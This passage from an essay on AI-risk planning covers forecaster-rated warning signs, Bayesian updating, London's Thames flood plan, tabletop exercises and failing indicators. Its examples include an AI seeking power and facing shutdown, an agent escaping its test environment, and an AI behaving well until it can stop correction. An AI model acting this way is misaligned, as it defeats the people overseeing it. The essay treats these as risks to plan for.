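The score for each question is its *value of information*, which measures how much the answer should change a person's estimate on average. Let *q* be the person's current probability of extinction and *p* the probability after learning the answer. The size of the change is

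*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The researchers calculated this for "yes" and for "no", and weighted each result by the probability the person gave that answer. They then divided the total by the highest score any question could get from that person. Scores range from 0% for a question that would change nothing to 100% for one that would settle the matter. An alarming event can therefore score low if it is very unlikely.

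| Sign | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, the internet, their assets, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
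| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Investment in AI is high, making it safe looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human goals | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters tended to learn more from questions about concrete harms, and experts from questions about whether AI was aligned. Among questions resolving by 2030, superforecasters rated those from the interviews about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This is a weak test, because the popular questions weren't meant to be warning signs.

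The scores are more discouraging for a planner who wants early warning. Even the best 2030 sign would resolve less than 4% of either group's uncertainty. Experts' scores averaged 0.6% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for the later ones, so the signs most informative to them would also leave the least time to act.

One person can also dominate these averages. A superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would, among other things, shut many people out of voting, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. The event accounted for half of this person's total extinction risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%), and their answers gave the question a score of 25%. Without them, the superforecasters' average would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.6%. The screening was also unreliable. A question about AI buying things on its own, which the researchers had picked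 at random from the lower half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

Some signs may also be hard to recognise. An AI agent's escape from its test environment in the summer of 2026 resembles the power-seeking sign in the table. But under the sign's exact wording, the escape counts only if the developers tried to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million.

### How far one sign can move a probability

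The experts' top 2030 sign, for example, was AI shutting many people out of voting, travel and so on. On average, they put the chance of this at 37% and the risk of extinction by 2100 at 17%. They thought that if the sign occurred, the extinction risk would be 1.9 times as high, or about 32%.

If the sign doesn't appear, the risk has to fall, because the two possibilities must average out to 17%:

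0.37 × 0.32 + 0.63 × *x* = 0.17, so *x* ≈ 0.08.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. These figures imply that the sign appears in about 70% of the futures that end in extinction and 30% of those that don't, a ratio of about 2.3. The starting odds are 17 to 83, or 0.205. Multiplying them by this ratio gives odds of 0.48, or a probability of 32%.

Even after the sign appears, extinction is less likely than not. Whether that matters depends on the measure the planner is considering. If the measure is worth taking only when the risk is above 25%, she should wait for the sign, provided there will still be time to act. If the threshold is 10%, she should start now and reconsider in 2031 if the sign hasn't appeared. If it is 50%, the sign makes no difference to her decision. The value-of-information score doesn't account for this, because it measures changes in belief whether or not they would change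 a decision.

The example also makes the sign look more informative than the experts found it. Someone who held exactly these average views would score it at about 10%, but the experts' own scores averaged 1.3%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that combining averages in this way can give a different result from the individual answers.

A combination of signs can shift estimates further. If AI caused mass deaths and experts also judged extinction-level pathogens feasible, the superforecasters would raise their estimate from 0.94% to 6.21%. They gave this combination a chance of about 3%. Their average starting estimate had already risen from 0.25% in the earlier survey, mostly because two people changed their minds, perhaps because of recent events or because they had thought through the scenarios. A planner shouldn't base a precise trigger on an estimate that can nearly quadruple between surveys.

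### Staged decisions on the Thames

London's flood planners use near-term signs to decide when to build flood defences. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012, sets out several possible sequences of measures and specifies what would make planners bring a measure forward, delay it or switch to another sequence. This method is called *adaptive pathways*.

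The Thames Barrier is a set of gates across the river that the Environment Agency closes when a very high tide is coming. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, so the gates can stay open for those. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and disrupts shipping. The limit is an average of 50 closures a year, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). In 2021 the barrier was almost 40 years old and nearing its 200th closure, or about five a year. The agency uses projections of high tides to estimate when closures will reach the limit, and it has to raise the upstream walls before then.

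The plan fixes how high the walls must be at each stage and lets the dates change. It works like a capability-conditional scenario, with sea level in place of AI capability. Unlike most AI thresholds, each stage has a projected date, so the agency can count back from it to decide when to start.

The agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, and updates the plan every ten years. The first ten-year monitoring review found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. River flows also seemed to be rising, but they vary so much naturally that the agency couldn't tell whether the change would last, and some signs need decades of data to interpret.

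The agency then changed several deadlines, which Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed to plan downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Raise the downstream defences | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Raise the upstream defences | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide what to do about the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
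| Have the new arrangement working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The first two rows are probably the most useful to AI planners. The deadline for the downstream defences stayed at 2040, but the agency had badly underestimated how long the planning would take. Planning therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Monitoring only the sea would not have revealed this, so lead times need regular review too.

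The 2012 plan favoured two options, improving the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer together, so the agency kept the others open too. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four types: an improved barrier, the existing barrier plus land set aside to store floodwater, a new barrier, and a barrier with locks that let boats through when it is closed. Waiting until 2040 to choose is safe only if thirty years is enough to get approval and build.

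The plan has shown that an organisation can change its deadlines when the evidence changes. Nobody can yet say whether it will protect London better than a fixed plan, because most of the expensive work has yet to be done. The plan also depends on other owners, since the Environment Agency owns just 12% of the estuary's flood defences.

AI planners could copy the staging, but they would have much less time. Suppose a water company needs four years to replace its control systems, with 18 months for design and contracts and 30 months for installation. If it does the first stage now, it needs only 30 months' warning instead of 48. If criminals have to wait six months for a downloadable equivalent of the best private model, the company needs its trigger about two years before that private model becomes dangerous.

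The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of AI hacking was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, it will double about five times in two years, so a trigger that gives two years' warning would have to be a model with roughly a thirtieth of the dangerous time horizon. Such a model might look harmless, and the company's directors might reasonably ask why it justifies spending money. The five-year review cycle that suits the Thames would be too slow.

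### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis while the organisers reveal it in stages. The crisis can be set years ahead and still test arrangements that exist today. For example, organisers might describe an AI agent in 2032 running on rented computers in five countries and disrupting British hospitals, then ask the officials who has the authority to order it shut down and whom they would telephone. If nobody knows, the officials have found a gap they can fix in 2026, and the answer will be useful even if the real incident involves banks rather than hospitals.

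Montgomery and Nelson use Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, as an example of how a largely fictional scenario can produce general lessons. The exercise's lessons did not depend on the attack happening as described. It showed that hospital capacity was short, that policymakers understood biological attacks poorly and had few ways to respond, and that they needed to involve the public in the response instead of treating people only as victims.

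There is much less evidence for AI exercises. No results published in 2025 or 2026 seem to show whether an AI tabletop exercise left anyone better prepared. At a somewhat similar event in 2023, forecasters and specialists spent two days using scenarios and forecasts to judge ways to reduce AI risk. However, according to Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, they were evaluating policies, not rehearsing an emergency.

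Nobody was responsible for the actions that came out of Exercise Alice, the British coronavirus exercise of 2016. To avoid this after an AI exercise, organisers could give each gap a named owner and a deadline. They could then run a different scenario a year later to see whether the gaps were still there. This would test whether officials had improved their general arrangements or only learned the answers to the first scenario.

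### When the signs fail

An AI benchmark stops being informative once models can do nearly everything on it, whereas a tide gauge will still work when the sea is a metre higher. A trigger based on the hacking test Cybench, where the best score reached 82% in 2025, would soon have been unable to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Researchers can write harder tests, but planners then have to work out what score on the new test corresponds to the old trigger. Planners could instead track real attacks, which can't saturate in this way, but some of the harm will have happened by the time they detect them.

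People may also manipulate a sign when money or policy depends on it. Page and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could misreport their views to push a policy they favour. A company could train a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer, or redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Using several measures from different sources helps, as does having an outside body choose them.

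Decision-makers may ignore even a well-chosen sign. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two forecasting tournaments, one run for the US Director of National Intelligence, which found that the policy process had essentially ignored the forecasts. The Thames plan is less vulnerable to this because the organisation that monitors the estuary also sets the deadlines. An AI planner might get a similar advantage by securing money in advance that she can spend only if the trigger occurs.

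Some dangers give no warning sign. A criminal group may attack without any visible preparation, and an AI system with harmful goals might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. Suppose that, because of such systems, the sign in the Bayesian example appears in 35% of futures that end in extinction, instead of 70%, and still appears in 30% of the others. Seeing the sign would then raise the estimated risk from 17% to only 19%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to only 16%. A planner would be wrong to take several quiet years as reassurance. If a protection against this kind of danger takes years to build, work on it has to start without waiting for a trigger.

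The slow loss of control in the early-2040s scenario is easier to watch for, because it should show up as a trend. Every year, a tax office could process a random sample of cases without AI and record the share its staff finished correctly and on time. If that share fell below, say, 60%, the office would have to train more people before giving AI more work. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the 60% threshold is a guess. But an office could start next year, and after a few years its managers would know whether their staff were losing the ability to do the work.
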